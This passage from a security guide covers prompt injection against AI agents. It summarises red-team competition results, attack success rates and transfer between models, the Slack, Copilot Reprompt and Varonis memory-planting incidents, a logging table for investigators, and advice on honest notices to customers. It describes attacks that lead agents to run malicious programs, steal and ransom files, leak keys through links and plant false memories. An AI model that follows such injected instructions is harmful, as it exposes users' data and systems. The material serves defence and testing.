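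The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 percent of cases. The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed these on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so that the attacks weren't tested on the tasks used to develop them. The best new attack succeeded in 81 percent of cases. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which hadn't been used in development.

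CAISI also looked at five attacker goals separately. On average, attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time with one attempt and 80 percent after 25 attempts, but both success and harm varied widely between goals. Getting the agent to run a malicious program often worked and could enable further attacks. A long sequence that stole files, deleted them and demanded a ransom worked less often but would be devastating. A team should report each harmful action separately, because the average can improve when attacks cause fewer harmless emails, even if theft is no less common.

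The model is old now, and the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The gap between 11% and 81% still matters to anyone reading a vendor's test results, because the only difference between the tests was the use of attacks written for that model.

A small team can't organise its own contest, but it can reuse attacks from other people's. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of 13 models, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A tester with limited time should therefore start with attacks that have beaten a strong model, and run each several times, because many failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had beaten.

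Test sets become less useful as models learn to resist the attacks in them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls such evaluations a "continuously moving target". Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, has held it six times since late 2025 and added a three-week bounty for attacks on finished agent products, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

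### What to log

PromptArmor thought its Slack attack would be very hard to trace because the answer didn't cite the attacker's message. The final step would have been even harder to see, because the user's browser sent the key straight to the attacker's server. Slack could have found such a theft in its own records only if it had kept the answer containing the link.

The user's request is not enough. In the Reprompt attack on Copilot, later instructions came from the attacker's server, so the opening prompt didn't show what he had taken, The Hacker News reports. For the email assistant, the product's code should record:

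| What an investigator will ask | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Whose text did the model read? | Every item in the context, with its source, author and time |
| Did a filter notice anything? | The detector's score and the threshold at the time |
| What did the assistant do? | Every tool call with its exact arguments and result, including blocked calls |
| What could have left? | Every outside request, and every link and image address in an answer |
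| What did the user approve? | The dialog as the user saw it, and the response |
| What is still there? | Every memory, calendar entry and file the assistant wrote, with its provenance label |
| Can we repeat it? | The versions of the model, the developer's instructions and the rules |

All the entries for a request should share one identifier. Dziemian and colleagues warn that agents' tool histories are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so an investigator must be able to search for one sender or web address across all users.

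These logs contain private data and attackers' text. Few people should have access to them, and the assistant shouldn't be able to read them. Saving only a reference to each document would protect privacy better, but an attacker may later edit or delete the original, so a team may have to keep full copies for a limited time.

A company shouldn't delete its logs too soon. Varonis reported a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patch on 18 August 2026, according to UNU. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have checked what happened during most of those eight months. The flaw also let a web page plant memories that survived a password change and signing out, the usual response to a compromised account. The team can use the record of memory writes to find the planted memories and delete them.

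### What to tell customers

Slack wrote in its own post that its patch addressed the reported issue. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, the company went further, saying it had acted "to ensure that malicious actors cannot exploit this issue". A vendor usually cannot be sure of that a day after a patch, especially when the cause is a model that may follow instructions in a stranger's text.

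"No evidence of unauthorized access" is honest if the company also explains where it looked. A customer learns more from a notice saying that the company searched all answers since 1 June for links to unknown servers, found none, and has no records from before that date.

Dziemian and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.5 percent for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. They say their rates shouldn't be read as measures of security in real use, partly because the attackers could see the whole conversation. A vendor that advertised "99.5 percent protection" on this evidence would mislead its customers. It can instead publish the date and conditions of the test, and the harmful actions the attackers caused.

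A vendor also should not exaggerate the danger to sell a safer version. The security organisation OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, but known incidents remain limited (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

The most useful promises to customers are about what the code enforces. The maker of the email assistant can say that the assistant reads mail from outsiders, that such mail may mislead its summaries, and that it can't send a file outside the company without the user's approval. Customers can check the last claim themselves. After a partial fix, they also need to know what is still vulnerable and what they should clean up, such as false memories in ChatGPT.
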